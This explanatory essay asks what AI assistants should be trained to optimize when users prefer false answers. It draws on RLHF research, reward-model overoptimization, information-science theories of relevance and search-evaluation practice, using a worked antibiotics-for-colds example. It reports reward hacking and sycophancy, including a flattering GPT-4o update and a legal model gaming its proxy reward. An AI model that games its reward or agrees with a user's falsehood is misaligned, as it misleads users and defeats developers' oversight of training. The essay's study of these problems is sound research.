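# What an AI assistant should optimize when users prefer answers that are not true

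## What could an assistant be trained to maximize?

An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. It is built on a language model, a large neural network that writes text piece by piece. Developers steer what the model writes with a training signal, a number or label used during training to make some answers more likely than others. Much of that signal comes from people, who rate answers, choose between two of them, or return to the assistant the next day.

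People sometimes prefer an answer that is false or misleading, and a model trained on their preferences can learn to give it. Search engines had this problem earlier. Information science, which studies how people find information, has spent some seventy years defining and measuring relevance, the quality that makes information worth retrieving for someone with a need. It has also documented measurements that went wrong. Every developer of an assistant has to choose a target, the quality that the training signal is supposed to represent, and this experience can inform that choice.

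### From raw text to an assistant

The model first learns to predict what comes next in a very large collection of text, mostly from the internet. Given a question about colds at this stage, it will continue the way web pages tend to, which might be with an answer, another question or an advertisement.

Next, the model learns to imitate good answers that people have written to sample requests. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this stage, instruction fine-tuning, as standard practice. Judging answers is quicker than writing them, so the last stage trains the model on judgments.

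The classic version of that stage comes from InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who ranked the model's answers to some 33,000 prompts, four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The team used these pairs to train a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. The pairs show only which answer was preferred, not what either should score, so training adjusts the reward model until the gap between two scores matches the odds that a contractor would prefer one answer to the other. Equal scores mean even odds, and a gap of about 1.1 means odds of three to one.

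Then, in reinforcement learning, the assistant answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the training procedure changes the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. People don't judge these answers individually. A penalty keeps the assistant from drifting too far from the version trained by imitation.

The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. InstructGPT was also more truthful. On tasks such as summarizing, where everything in the answer should come from a supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. So training on people's choices does not in itself make a model less truthful.

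The contractors who made these choices were not the users who had sent in the prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues noted that a contractor might misread what a user had wanted. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The team also knew that the training signal differed from its target. Contractors put helpfulness to the user first during training, but for the final evaluations the team asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about".

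Newer pipelines combine several signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew an overly flattering update to its GPT-4o model, lists whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the company's published rules, and whether users like them. Users' reactions count again in A/B tests, which give different versions of a system to random groups of users and compare their behaviour. In these tests, OpenAI looks at thumbs up and down, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. A forum post, *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, argues that picking releases this way selects for models that keep people coming back. The argument seems sound as far as it goes, because choosing among finished models is also a form of optimization, whatever the reward model scores.

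### Why a good proxy goes bad

Approval scores and return visits are proxies that developers use in place of a target they cannot measure directly. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, describes the problem with proxies: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Suppose an answer's score equals its real quality plus an error. For an answer picked at random, the error may be small and harmless. But the top-scoring answer out of a thousand probably ranks first partly because of its quality and partly because the error raised its score. These errors become more extreme as selection gets stronger.

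*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in their place. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimized against the smaller models, either by reinforcement learning or by generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest score. With more optimization, the gold model's score first rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. The gold score was higher when the smaller models were made larger or trained on more comparisons.

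Mild random error cannot produce that fall, which requires more extreme errors or some other mechanism. Gao and colleagues show that with mild error, real quality keeps rising with the score, but by less than the score does. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) states the condition in terms of tails, meaning how often extreme values occur. Strong optimization stays useful if extreme quality is more common than extreme error. If extreme error is more common, the highest-scoring answers are increasingly those with the largest errors, and further optimization first stops helping and can then do harm.

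The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the usual outcome of reward hacking as a model that learns to look good under evaluation without meeting the real aim. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), for example, a legal reasoning model was trained on a proxy tied to surface features of its text. Its proxy reward rose from -0.5 to +1.7 while its true reward stayed around zero.

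Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the distance an assistant can safely move from its starting point grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from a thousand comparisons to a million would only about double that distance.

In both experiments, a large reward model's preferences count as the truth by definition, so the researchers measured how badly a proxy can mispredict those preferences. But whoever judges the answers can also be wrong about the world, and more comparisons cannot fix that. A perfect reward model would predict what people choose, so where people choose a falsehood, it would give the falsehood the higher score.

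### One question, three answers

Suppose a user writes that antibiotics always clear their colds and asks which one to request from the doctor. Consider three possible replies.

- Answer A agrees and names an antibiotic.
- Answer B explains that viruses cause colds, that antibiotics do not help, and that rest, fluids, honey for a cough and ordinary pain relievers can ease the symptoms.
- Answer C is a correct passage on the structure of viruses, of no use to anyone with a blocked nose.

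There is little medical dispute here. *Manage Common Cold*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), supports B and adds that needless antibiotics can cause rashes, severe allergic reactions and a dangerous form of diarrhea. A fact sheet from CDC (2026) adds that colds get better by themselves, which probably explains the user's confidence, since every cold they treated with antibiotics did go away.

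*Public knowledge, beliefs and behaviours related to antimicrobial resistance and antibiotics* (Shields, Epton and colleagues, 2026) reviewed surveys from high-income countries and found that an average of 44% of respondents thought antibiotics work on colds or flu. This is a plain average over 13 studies whose results ranged from 13% to 86%, so it is a better guide to how widespread the error is overall than to its rate in any one country.

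Patients' ratings of doctors give a hint about whether such a user would actually rate A above B. *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice* (Kambam, Salehian and colleagues, 2024) covers 47,695 rated video visits for colds and bronchitis, chosen so that antibiotics were not called for. Doctors and nurse practitioners got five stars in 97.7% of the visits that ended with an antibiotic, 95.6% of those with some other prescription and 92.4% of those with none. One-star ratings were rare in all three groups, but made up 2.4% of the visits without a prescription and 0.1% of those with an antibiotic. Kambam and colleagues doubt that the differences in five-star ratings are meaningful, and because prescriptions were not assigned at random, other differences between the visits may explain part of the gap. Visits with other prescriptions,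 often a cough medicine or a nasal spray, showed more than half of the increase in five-star ratings seen with antibiotics. Perhaps patients partly reward having something to take, which B can offer honestly.

Other evidence is weaker still. In *Association of antibiotics with veteran visit satisfaction and antibiotic expectations*, US veterans with respiratory infections rated their satisfaction at 67.7 points if they received antibiotics and 66.9 if they did not, a difference that chance could easily explain. *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?*, a study of coughing patients in several countries, found lower satisfaction without antibiotics only among patients who had hoped for them. Those patients' odds of being satisfied were about 0.4 times as high when they went without. The average pull toward A therefore looks small, possibly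 zero, and it shows up mainly in people who already want the drug, like the user in the example.

### Six candidate targets

Developers could aim the training signal at any of six qualities, and the three answers come out differently under each.

| Target | Likely ranking | What one must know to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | A, then B, then C | What the user does next |
| Approval | A first for this user, B first for an informed rater | Who is judging |
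| Topical relevance | A and B level, C behind | The subject of the question |
| Utility | B, then C, then A | What the user is trying to achieve, and how it went |
| Accuracy | B and C level, A last | The facts |
| Representativeness | None | A reference mix and a set of items to compare with it |

Engagement is what users do with a system, such as clicking, continuing a conversation and returning. A probably gets more engagement than B, because a pleased user may well ask about doses and come back with the next cold. This is only a guess, though, since an indignant reply to B also counts if the developer measures engagement by number of messages.

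Approval is what users say they like, through a thumbs-up, a rating or a choice between two answers. It depends heavily on who is asked. The user in the example may well prefer A, while a paid rater who knows some medicine, or takes a minute to look it up, will prefer B. A developer who reports training on "human preferences" hasn't specified whose preferences were used.

Topical relevance means being about the subject of the question, whether or not the answer is true or useful. A and B are both squarely about antibiotics for colds, so this target cannot tell them apart. (Information scientists disagree about whether relevance in a fuller sense requires truth.)

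Utility is how much an answer helps the user achieve their aim. If the aim is to feel better without needless risk, B is best, C wastes a minute, and A may cause side effects for no benefit. If the aim is to get a prescription, A is the useful answer. Somebody therefore has to decide which aim counts. Observing the outcome doesn't remove that need, because the cold will clear whichever answer the user follows, and a user who took the antibiotic will sincerely report that it worked.

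This difficulty affects utility, a target that OpenAI has publicly embraced. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success in favor of whether users leave having done what they came for. But the company also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and so uses engagement as a proxy for utility. For the user with the cold, the less useful answer could easily score higher on that proxy.

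Accuracy, meaning how well an answer agrees with the facts, ranks A last, as it should. But it cannot separate B from C, and an assistant that maximized accuracy alone could score very well by stating safe truths that nobody had asked for. Accuracy and topical relevance together pick out B, because A is inaccurate and C is off topic.

Representativeness is how closely the mix of things a system shows matches a stated reference mix. It suits a question like what doctors look like, where a set of pictures can match or misrepresent the make-up of the profession. It doesn't help in judging a single answer about a settled fact, and applying it to the example would do harm. With public opinion as the reference, an assistant would endorse antibiotics for colds in about 44% of its answers.

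### What search engines have in common with assistants

Search engines and assistants both choose what a person reads and learn from the reaction. Google says it uses aggregated data on how people interact with results to help estimate relevance. It also employs outside raters, but it uses their ratings as a benchmark and not to rank results directly. Raters of an assistant can have more influence, since their choices train the reward model. People also use search engines and assistants for some of the same needs. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of a study of ChatGPT use up to mid-2025, about 21% of requests sought information and another 28% sought practical guidance.

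The comparison with search engines weakens once the answer appears. Someone who types "antibiotics for a cold" into a search engine gets a list of pages by different authors, and a click on one is weak evidence about that page. An assistant writes a single text. Allan, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Future of Information Retrieval Research in the Age of Generative AI*, the report of a workshop of 44 experts, say it is unclear what counts as meaningful feedback without clicks. They suggest looking at whether users rephrase the question, ask for more detail or ask nothing further. These signs are hard to interpret, since a user who asks nothing after answer B may have accepted it or gone to ask someone else. The report also notes that generated answers always appear confident, so A and B would sound equally sure, and the user would see no competing page beside either.

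A second difference is that conversation gives the assistant more information about the user. Ai, Dou and Zhang (2025), in *Improving GenIR Systems Based on User Feedback*, observe that people now tell these systems their requests, intentions and interests outright, often over many turns. A search for "antibiotics for a cold" doesn't show what the searcher believes, but a user might tell an assistant that they think antibiotics cure colds and that they want some. The assistant can use that information to correct the mistake or to agree with it, and training on this user's approval will tend to favour agreement.

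## Does an answer have to be true to be relevant?

Most theories of relevance proposed by information scientists do not require an answer to be true. Answer A, which tells a user with a cold which antibiotic to request, is wrong, but it can count as relevant under nearly all of them. Under the few theories that exclude it, relevance depends on how a rational questioner, or people who know the subject, would judge the answer, rather than on how the actual user judges it.

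Saracevic (2007), a two-part review of some thirty years of work on relevance, reports that the discussion began in the early 1950s with complaints about "false drops", items that a retrieval system returned but nobody wanted, even if they were true. Saracevic also found that almost every later definition fits one template, in which relevance is the degree of some relation, such as fit or usefulness, between an item and a need, as determined by some judge. Under this template, an item's truth affects its relevance only if truth is part of the relation or the need, or if the judge considers it, and most definitions include no such requirement.

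### Being on topic and being part of a proof

Topical relevance became the working standard largely because it is the easiest kind of relevance to handle. Systems approximate it by matching words, and true and false pages on the same subject use mostly the same words.

Saracevic distinguishes weak relevance from strong relevance, which people derive by thinking about what they read. In one of his examples, the information scientists Don Swanson and Neil Smalheiser combined articles in several areas of medicine to infer causal links between phenomena that nobody had connected before. Clinical tests later confirmed the links. The articles were relevant to each other without sharing a topic. They were also relevant before anyone knew whether the links were real. This is a decent argument against making truth a condition of relevance, because researchers need to judge which documents are relevant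 while the facts are still unknown.

In 1971 William Cooper proposed a stricter definition, logical relevance. As Mizzaro, in *How many relevances in information retrieval?* (1998), sets it out, a sentence *s* is relevant to a statement *r* if there is a set of premises *M* such that:

- *s* belongs to *M*;
- *M* entails *r*, meaning that *r* must be true if everything in *M* is true;
- *M* without *s* does not entail *r*.

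A yes-or-no question becomes two statements, one for each possible answer. A document is relevant if at least one of its sentences is relevant to either statement.

Suppose the question is "Do antibiotics cure colds?" and A contains the sentences "antibiotics cure infections" and "a cold is an infection". Both are relevant because together they entail "yes", and neither does so alone. B might contain "viruses cause colds" and "antibiotics cure nothing that viruses cause", which entail "no" in the same way. If C, the passage on the structure of viruses, mentions that viruses lack the structures antibiotics attack, that sentence can be a step in a longer proof that antibiotics do not cure colds. So all three answers are logically relevant, even though the first premise in A is false, because entailment depends only on what would follow if the premises were true.

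False sentences cause a further problem for this definition. In ordinary logic, two sentences that contradict each other together entail every sentence. If a collection includes both "antibiotics cure colds" and "antibiotics do not cure colds", the definition makes the pair relevant to a question about train times. Logicians have built relevance logics, which reject such inferences, but as of 2007 Saracevic knew of no attempt to apply them to the study of relevance in information science.

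In 1973, Patrick Wilson tried to improve on Cooper's definition with situational relevance. According to Mizzaro, Wilson took into account the person's situation, their goals and the information they already have. He also allowed inductive reasoning, in which evidence makes a conclusion more probable without proving it. This fits the user with the cold fairly well, since the information they already have includes earlier recoveries that make the drug look effective. Given that information, A bears directly on the decision the user thinks they face, which is what to ask the doctor for. B also bears on it, because it makes the plan look less likely to work. C does not, unless the user can see how the structure of viruses relates to pills. Wilson's account, as Mizzaro describes it, does not require the user's existing information to be accurate.

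### Usefulness and the user's state of mind

Cooper later argued for utility. Mizzaro reads Cooper's two 1973 articles as distinguishing relevance to a topic alone from relevance to a topic, task and context together. Saracevic (1996), in *Relevance reconsidered*, lists Cooper among those who wanted utility to replace topical relevance. In Saracevic's view, they did not succeed, but they established utility as a distinct and important kind of relevance.

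A ranks last on utility if the aim is to feel better without needless risk. But utility measures only what happens to people who follow an answer, so a falsehood with good consequences would be acceptable. For example, an assistant could tell the user that antibiotics make colds last longer. That is untrue, but it might keep some people away from needless pills more reliably than B's patient explanation. A developer who finds that unacceptable has to specify accuracy as a separate goal alongside utility.

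A narrower sense of utility is even more permissive. Saracevic describes a nested scheme by Dagobert Soergel, in which an item is topically relevant if it can help answer the question, pertinent if the user can also understand and use it, and useful if it also tells the user something new. A is easy to understand, and the name of the drug may well be new to the user. Read literally, the scheme could then make A useful to this user, unless "help answer" already means "help answer correctly".

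Swanson made a different distinction in 1986, between subjective and objective relevance. An answer is subjectively relevant if the person asking says it is, because "the requester is the final arbiter", in a phrase that Saracevic quotes. If this user likes A, that is enough to make A relevant in this sense. A developer who trains an assistant on the user's thumbs-up adopts much the same rule, perhaps without meaning to.

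Swanson treats objective relevance as a logical relation between a request and a document, which can hold even if nobody has noticed it. The term is a little misleading, because "objective" here means independent of anyone's state of mind, and a false document can be relevant in this sense just as a true one can. Swanson allowed for degrees of confirmation, so evidence could count against a document, but the document would still bear on the request. He thought that describing subjective relevance for a search was "essentially intractable".

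In 1992 Stephen Harter rejected topical relevance and proposed psychological relevance, under which an item is relevant if it changes what goes on in the reader's mind in a given context. This favours B if the user accepts it, because B would overturn their belief that antibiotics work, while A adds little to that belief beyond a name. But by the same criterion, an answer that talks a well-informed person into a new falsehood would also be highly relevant, because it changes their mind a great deal. Saracevic credits Harter with opening up the debate, but notes that nobody had tested the idea and that Harter himself discussed how hard it would be to apply.

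### Theories that ask for truth

Harter borrowed his main concepts from Relevance Theory, an account of communication by Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson (no connection with Patrick Wilson's work). In a 2004 version that Saracevic quotes, an input is more relevant to a person the greater its "positive cognitive effects", and less relevant the more effort it takes to process. A positive effect is an actual improvement in what the person believes, so coming to believe something false does not count. On that reading A fails, at least in its central claim, and B succeeds if it corrects the user. C might slightly improve their knowledge of viruses, but would take a lot of effort to process.

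But the user cannot apply this test, because a false belief that has just been strengthened feels the same to them as a true one. Effort is easier to notice, and A takes less of it, because being agreed with is easier than being corrected. Saracevic has a more basic objection, which is that Sperber and Wilson argue from invented conversations between two characters. Two decades after the theory first appeared, he could find no experiments that tested it.

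In *Understanding Epistemic Relevance*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2007) makes truth a condition of relevance. He starts from the case where someone asks a question and the information answers it, which makes the information relevant to them. He then treats relevance as a matter of degree that depends on how accurate the information is as an answer and how likely the person would be to ask the question, so information can be relevant to people who have not asked. Floridi holds that false content is not information, and that a rational person would not ask a question to get an answer they knew was false.

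One of his examples is a student who replies "Napoleon" when asked who fought at Thermopylae. The reply is irrelevant to anyone who wants to learn about the battle, but it may be very relevant to a teacher who wants to know how much history the student has learned. This example helps answer the objection that falsehoods can matter a lot, as a suspect's lie matters to a detective. The lie gives the detective true information about the suspect, but that information answers a different question from the one the suspect was asked. In the same way, A could be relevant to a researcher who studies the mistakes of AI assistants, and irrelevant to someone who wants to get over a cold. Other philosophers, including Keith Devlin and James Fetzer, hold that information can be false. Some of that dispute is about the word "information", but it matters for a training target whether a falsehood that the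 user believes earns any credit.

Floridi also answers the objection that his definition of relevance is circular because being rational seems to require being able to tell what is relevant. He replies by defining rationality without mentioning relevance. A rational person only has to perceive their surroundings, act on them, have preferences and choose the action with the highest expected utility. The reply seems sound, but the theory still describes an idealized questioner.

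That matters for the user with the cold, because "Which antibiotic should I request?" presupposes that some antibiotic is worth requesting. Floridi sets aside such loaded questions, which commit anyone who answers them to part of what they presuppose, so his theory does not cover the request as the user typed it. For B to count as relevant and A as irrelevant, someone first has to replace the request with a question the user did not ask, such as "What would help with this cold?"

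Birger Hjørland bases the standard of relevance on knowledge of the subject. According to Saracevic, Hjørland argued in a 2002 article against studying knowledge by studying individuals, and for seeing what a person knows in its historical, cultural and social setting. On this view, medicine determines what is relevant to treating a cold, whatever the user's opinion. That rules out A as advice and favours B, though C may interest a virologist.

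But experts don't always agree. Hjørland examined four schools of thought about knowledge (empiricism, rationalism, historicism and pragmatism) and found that each leads to a different criterion of relevance. This hardly matters for colds, where the evidence is one-sided. In a field where experts are split between these schools, a developer would have to choose one. If a whole field is mistaken, a falsehood that its experts believe would presumably count as relevant until they discover the mistake.

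### Where the six targets fit

Saracevic sorts these ideas into five kinds of relevance, which differ in what the item has to be related to:

- **System relevance** relates an item to a query, as some algorithm computes it.
- **Topical relevance** relates it to the subject of the query.
- **Cognitive relevance** relates it to what the user knows, with novelty and information quality among the criteria.
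- **Situational relevance**, or utility, relates it to the user's task or problem.
- **Affective relevance** relates it to the user's goals and emotions, with satisfaction as one criterion.

The score from a reward model is a system relevance in this sense. It is a computed guess at one of the other kinds.

Mizzaro makes finer distinctions, classifying relevance on four dimensions: what the user gets (a summary record, a document or the information in it), which version of the need it should match, at what time, and which of topic, task and context count. With three options for the first dimension, four for the second and seven possible combinations of topic, task and context, there are 84 kinds of relevance at any one moment.

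Mizzaro's second dimension is the most helpful here. It separates the user's real information need from the need they perceive, the request they express and the query the system receives. In his example, a professor asks a student to write about information filtering, but the student misunderstands and looks for material on information retrieval. Documents that match the query perfectly may be useless for the assignment. The user with the cold similarly perceives a need for the name of a drug but really needs relief, so A matches the perceived need and B matches the real one.

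| Target | Nearest kind in Saracevic's list | Need it is measured against, in Mizzaro's terms | Can a believed falsehood do well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | None; it is behaviour from which one might infer relevance | Mostly the perceived need | Yes |
| Approval | Affective | The perceived need | Yes |
| Topical relevance | Topical | The query or request, by topic only | Yes |
| Utility | Situational | The real need, with task and context | Yes, if acting on it helps |
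| Accuracy | None; information quality comes closest | None | No |
| Representativeness | None; it describes a set of items | None | Depends on the reference mix |

Neither scheme has a separate row for accuracy. Mizzaro can still fault A for failing to meet the user's real need, but only if someone knows what that need is. He suspects that relevance gets harder to measure as the measurement gets closer to the real need, and compares this to indeterminacy in quantum physics. Approval is easy to collect partly because it reflects only the need users perceive.

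### What people look for in a document

Researchers have also asked people directly what makes a document relevant to them. Saracevic (2007) summarizes these studies in the second part of the review. Linda Schamber interviewed 30 users of weather information and sorted their criteria into 22 categories. Carol Barry interviewed 18 academic users who had requested literature searches and sorted theirs into 23. Barry and Schamber compared their results in 1998 and found ten criteria in common. They concluded that the overlap was high, even though they had studied very different people and sources.

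Saracevic's 1996 article, drawing on studies of how people judge relevance, lists perceived accuracy, reliability and quality among the things they consider. People therefore care whether a document is right, but they can only go by how accurate it seems to them. The same list includes their own beliefs and preferences, and a reader who checks a document's reliability against what they already believe will find it reliable if it agrees with them.

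A list of criteria doesn't show how much each one matters. Accuracy could be one of 23 categories and still decide most cases, or people could mention it in interviews and rarely act on it. There are a few hints that topic and novelty come first. Howard studied nine graduate students choosing documents for an assignment and found 32 personal criteria, which she sorted under two headings, topicality and informativeness, with no heading for reliability. This is weak evidence, because the study had only nine people and another researcher might have grouped the criteria differently.

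Observing decisions as people make them comes closer to measuring what matters. Fidel and Crandall asked 15 engineering information users to think aloud in 34 sessions while they kept or deleted technical reports, and identified 13 reasons for finding a report relevant and 14 for finding it not relevant. Smithson followed 22 graduate students through a semester-long report. Of the documents they judged relevant at the start, 82% were still relevant to them at the end, but they cited only 12%. Citation is a crude sign of use, and the share cited varied a lot between students. Even so, people seem to call a document relevant much more readily than they rely on it.

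Most of these participants were students or academics, who have some training in judging sources. Saracevic suggests that people with little expertise in a subject judge relevance much as a machine does, by matching topics. If so, the user with the cold would find it hard to give reliability much weight, however much they care about it.

### When the reader is a language model

Language models are now often the readers of retrieved text. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches for documents and passes them to a model, which uses them to write an answer. A document can be on topic without improving that answer. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Relevance* that retrieval for this purpose should aim at utility, which they define as how much the retrieved text improves the quality of what the model writes.

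This kind of utility is easier to measure than usefulness to a person. If the correct answer is known, researchers can compare the model's output with it, or measure the probability the model assigns to it with and without the document. Suppose a model gives the right answer to "Do antibiotics cure colds?" with a probability of 40% on its own, 80% after reading B and 20% after reading A. B has positive utility and A has negative utility. C might raise the probability a little if the model can make the inference that most people with a cold would not bother to make.

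Truth does matter here, through the reference answer, but it applies to what the model writes and only indirectly to what it reads. A document that reaches the right conclusion by bad reasoning (for example, that antibiotics fail on colds because colds are an allergy) could raise the probability of a correct answer and so count as useful. A true document can also count for almost nothing, because a model that is already 99% sure of the right answer gains little from B. If the model also ignores A, which is false, both documents score about zero.

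Zhang and colleagues discuss this dependence on the reader as model-specific utility, and note that usefulness also depends on which other documents the model has. A second correct page on colds may add nothing after the first, but it may supply a missing step when the question takes several steps to answer.

Known answers are expensive to collect, so some researchers have a strong model write its own answer and then label documents by how useful they are for it. This weakens the link between usefulness and truth. If the model writes that antibiotics cure colds, documents like A will look useful and documents like B will not. Utility then measures agreement with the labelling model, which is fine where that model is right. The same question arises when systems are trained to search by reinforcement learning, with the quality of the final answer as the reward. A document's usefulness in training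 can track truth no better than the standard used to grade the answer.

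## How do test collections score relevance, and where have they misled?

Information scientists never agreed on what relevance is, but they still needed to compare search engines. So they had people grade how relevant documents were to queries, and treated the grades as the truth. A test collection is a package of documents, queries and grades that researchers can reuse to score any number of search engines, with little extra work and no live users.

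### From Cranfield to TREC

The design of test collections comes from experiments that Cyril Cleverdon ran at Cranfield, in England, in the 1960s. Researchers fix a set of documents and a set of queries, and assessors record which documents are relevant to each query. Each search engine then ranks the documents for every query, and a formula scores its rankings against the assessors' record.

Cleverdon's team searched the entire collection by hand for each query, which is feasible for a few thousand documents at most. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run since 1991, uses collections of millions of documents, so it relies on pooling, an idea from the 1970s. Soboroff (2024), writing from NIST, describes the procedure in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*. Participating teams submit their engines' rankings,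 NIST merges the top results from each into a pool, and assessors grade only the pool. Every other document counts as not relevant. Even with pooling, a typical set of queries takes six contractors two to four weeks to judge.

According to Soboroff, the design makes the simplifying assumptions that a document is relevant if it is on topic, that its relevance doesn't depend on what else the searcher has read, and that the assessors' judgments represent those of all users.

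### Working out a score

A common score for a ranking is normalized discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG. Each result earns its grade, divided by a number that grows with its position in the list. If *g*₁ is the grade of the first result, *g*₂ of the second and so on, then for the top *k* results:

DCG = *g*₁/log₂(2) + *g*₂/log₂(3) + … + *g*ₖ/log₂(*k* + 1)

nDCG = DCG / (the DCG of the best possible ranking)

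Take three results with grades 3, 0 and 2. The divisors are 1, 1.585 and 2, so DCG is 3 + 0 + 1 = 4. The best order would be 3, 2, 0, with a DCG of 3 + 1.26 + 0 = 4.26. The list therefore scores 4/4.26, or 0.94. (A common variant uses 2 to the power of the grade, minus 1, in place of the grade itself. It gives 0.96.)

This assumes that the assessors found every relevant page. If the collection also held a fourth page that deserved a 3, the best list would be graded 3, 3, 2, with a DCG of 5.89, and the same three results would score only 0.68.

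Standard nDCG also takes no account of truth unless the grades do. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) gives the grades that TREC used in 2024. A passage earns a 3 if it is devoted to the query and contains at least part of an answer, and a 2 if the answer is a bit unclear or buried in other material. Suppose someone searches for "antibiotics for a cold" and gets, in this order, a blunt page that recommends an antibiotic, a page about cold weather, and a long, careful page that eventually explains why antibiotics won't help. An assessor who applied the definitions literally could grade these 3, 0 and 2. Swapping the blunt page and the careful one would help the searcher, but the engine's score would drop from 0.94 to 0.82. An assessor who knew some medicine might mark the blunt page down, and some researchers have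 designed scores that penalize falsehood.

### What happens when assessors disagree

Usually one person grades all the documents for a TREC query, and someone else would have graded them differently. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (2000), Voorhees tested how much this matters by having additional assessors judge the same documents. The overlap between assessors was only 0.36, where 1 would be complete agreement. But when Voorhees scored the search engines again with the new judgments, only about one pair of engines in eighteen switched order (a Kendall's tau of 0.89).

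Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, repeated Voorhees's experiment on a newer collection, with short passages, four relevance grades and no description of what the searcher wanted. Eight academics regraded passages for 43 queries and agreed even less than the original experiment's assessors had. For a query about types of a speech disorder that cerebral palsy causes, one assessor imagined a worried sibling, while another imagined a medical reader and rejected nearly everything. Even so, the system rankings produced by the old and new judgments were similar, with a Kendall's tau of about 0.9.

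So test collections are quite robust to disagreement between assessors, probably because scores average over many queries and individual quirks largely cancel out. But mistakes that assessors share don't cancel out. If most assessors believed that antibiotics cure colds, replacing one assessor with another would barely change the ranking, which would still be wrong.

In 2001, Soboroff and two colleagues ranked search engines using documents from TREC pools that they had labelled as relevant at random. The best engines looked like the worst. Javed Aslam and Robert Savell explained that the random labels tended to fall on documents that many engines had retrieved, so the experiment had measured popularity. The best engines scored badly because they found relevant documents that the others had missed.

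Parry and colleagues also found a limit on how high a score can usefully go. They treated their own assessors' grades as a search engine's output and scored them against the official grades. The assessors reached an nDCG of about 0.81 on the top ten results, and the best engines already reach 0.78 to 0.80. An engine that scored much higher would probably have learned the original assessors' particular opinions. Some engines built on large language models also moved a lot in the ranking when the grades changed, which may be an early sign of this.

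### Documents that nobody graded

Pooling introduces a different bias. In *Bias and the Limits of Pooling for Large Collections* (2007), Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues found that when a pool is too small for its collection, it favours relevant documents that contain the words of the query's title. Search engines tend to rank pages with those words first. In a small collection, the pool also includes relevant pages that use other words. In a very large collection, pages with the query's words fill the pool, and assessors never see the rest. A page on why penicillin does nothing for rhinovirus infections might then count as irrelevant to "antibiotics for a cold", and an engine that returned it would lose points.

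Buckley and colleagues showed the bias in a collection from TREC 2005 and thought a much larger one probably had it too. The bias came from which documents the assessors received, so more careful assessors wouldn't have helped. But it doesn't necessarily affect every new kind of search engine. Thomas, Craswell and colleagues (2026) say in *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval* that similar fears for engines based on neural networks turned out to be premature.

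### Better scores and no better searching

A higher score doesn't always mean that people find things more easily, though it should. Andrew Turpin and William Hersh studied why in *Why Batch and User Evaluations Do Not Give the Same Results* (2001). The system with better scores ranked more relevant documents near the top for real users' queries, but those users did no better at their tasks, most likely because people with the weaker system read further down the list.

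Those tasks were fairly involved, so Turpin and Scholer (2006) tried simpler ones in *User Performance Versus Precision Measures For Simple Search Tasks*. They gave people result lists of varying quality, as measured by mean average precision, another score based on assessors' judgments. List quality did not significantly affect how quickly people found a first relevant document. It slightly affected how many they found in five minutes, but only when the lists differed greatly in quality.

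Thomas and colleagues cite other laboratory studies in which standard scores agree fairly well with what searchers say about the results. These findings are compatible, because people may notice and say that one list is better but still complete the task with the other.

Scores in the early TREC web tests led researchers to a wrong conclusion about hyperlinks. Several teams used links to rank pages and found that they didn't help, or even made results worse. Thomas and colleagues point out that links are in fact extremely useful in web search, and that the test's tasks and relevance criteria didn't represent how people use the web. For example, someone who types an airline's name often wants the airline's own site, which links help identify because so many other sites point to it. But if assessors reward any page about the airline, a system gets no extra credit for finding the official site.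 Running more queries and hiring more assessors could have just made the teams more confident in the same wrong conclusion.

### The system, the evaluation and the target

Thomas and colleagues describe such failures in terms of two gaps. A system produces results, an evaluation scores them, and the target is what the developers really care about. The first gap, between the system and the evaluation, is easy to measure because it is the shortfall in the score. The second is between the evaluation and the target, and an evaluation is valid when this gap is small. Most research papers try to close the first gap and assume the second is small, which is roughly what happened with hyperlinks.

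They propose six principles for checking validity:

1. Define the target precisely enough that an independent researcher could apply the definition. Examples of bad results are often the easiest place to start.
2. Check that the evaluation behaves as theory says it should. If completeness is part of quality, an answer that leaves out half the facts should score lower.
3. Check reliability, by repeating the evaluation or drawing a new sample. At Bing, Microsoft's search engine, the results of A/B tests differed by 20% depending on whether analysts grouped the data by interaction, session or person.
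4. Compare the evaluation with others that should measure the same thing. Agreement is weak evidence, because two measures can share a flaw. Both clicks and a relevance score might, for instance, favour pages with the query's words in the title.
5. Test whether the evaluation predicts the judgments of people who really had the need, or whether it notices when someone makes results worse on purpose.
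6. Have knowledgeable people read individual cases, and accept that some error will remain.

The fifth principle depends on "gold" judgments. Thomas and colleagues define a gold assessor as someone who had the information need and has expertise in the topic. Other assessors are third parties, who are cheaper and easier to find but have to guess what the searcher wanted.

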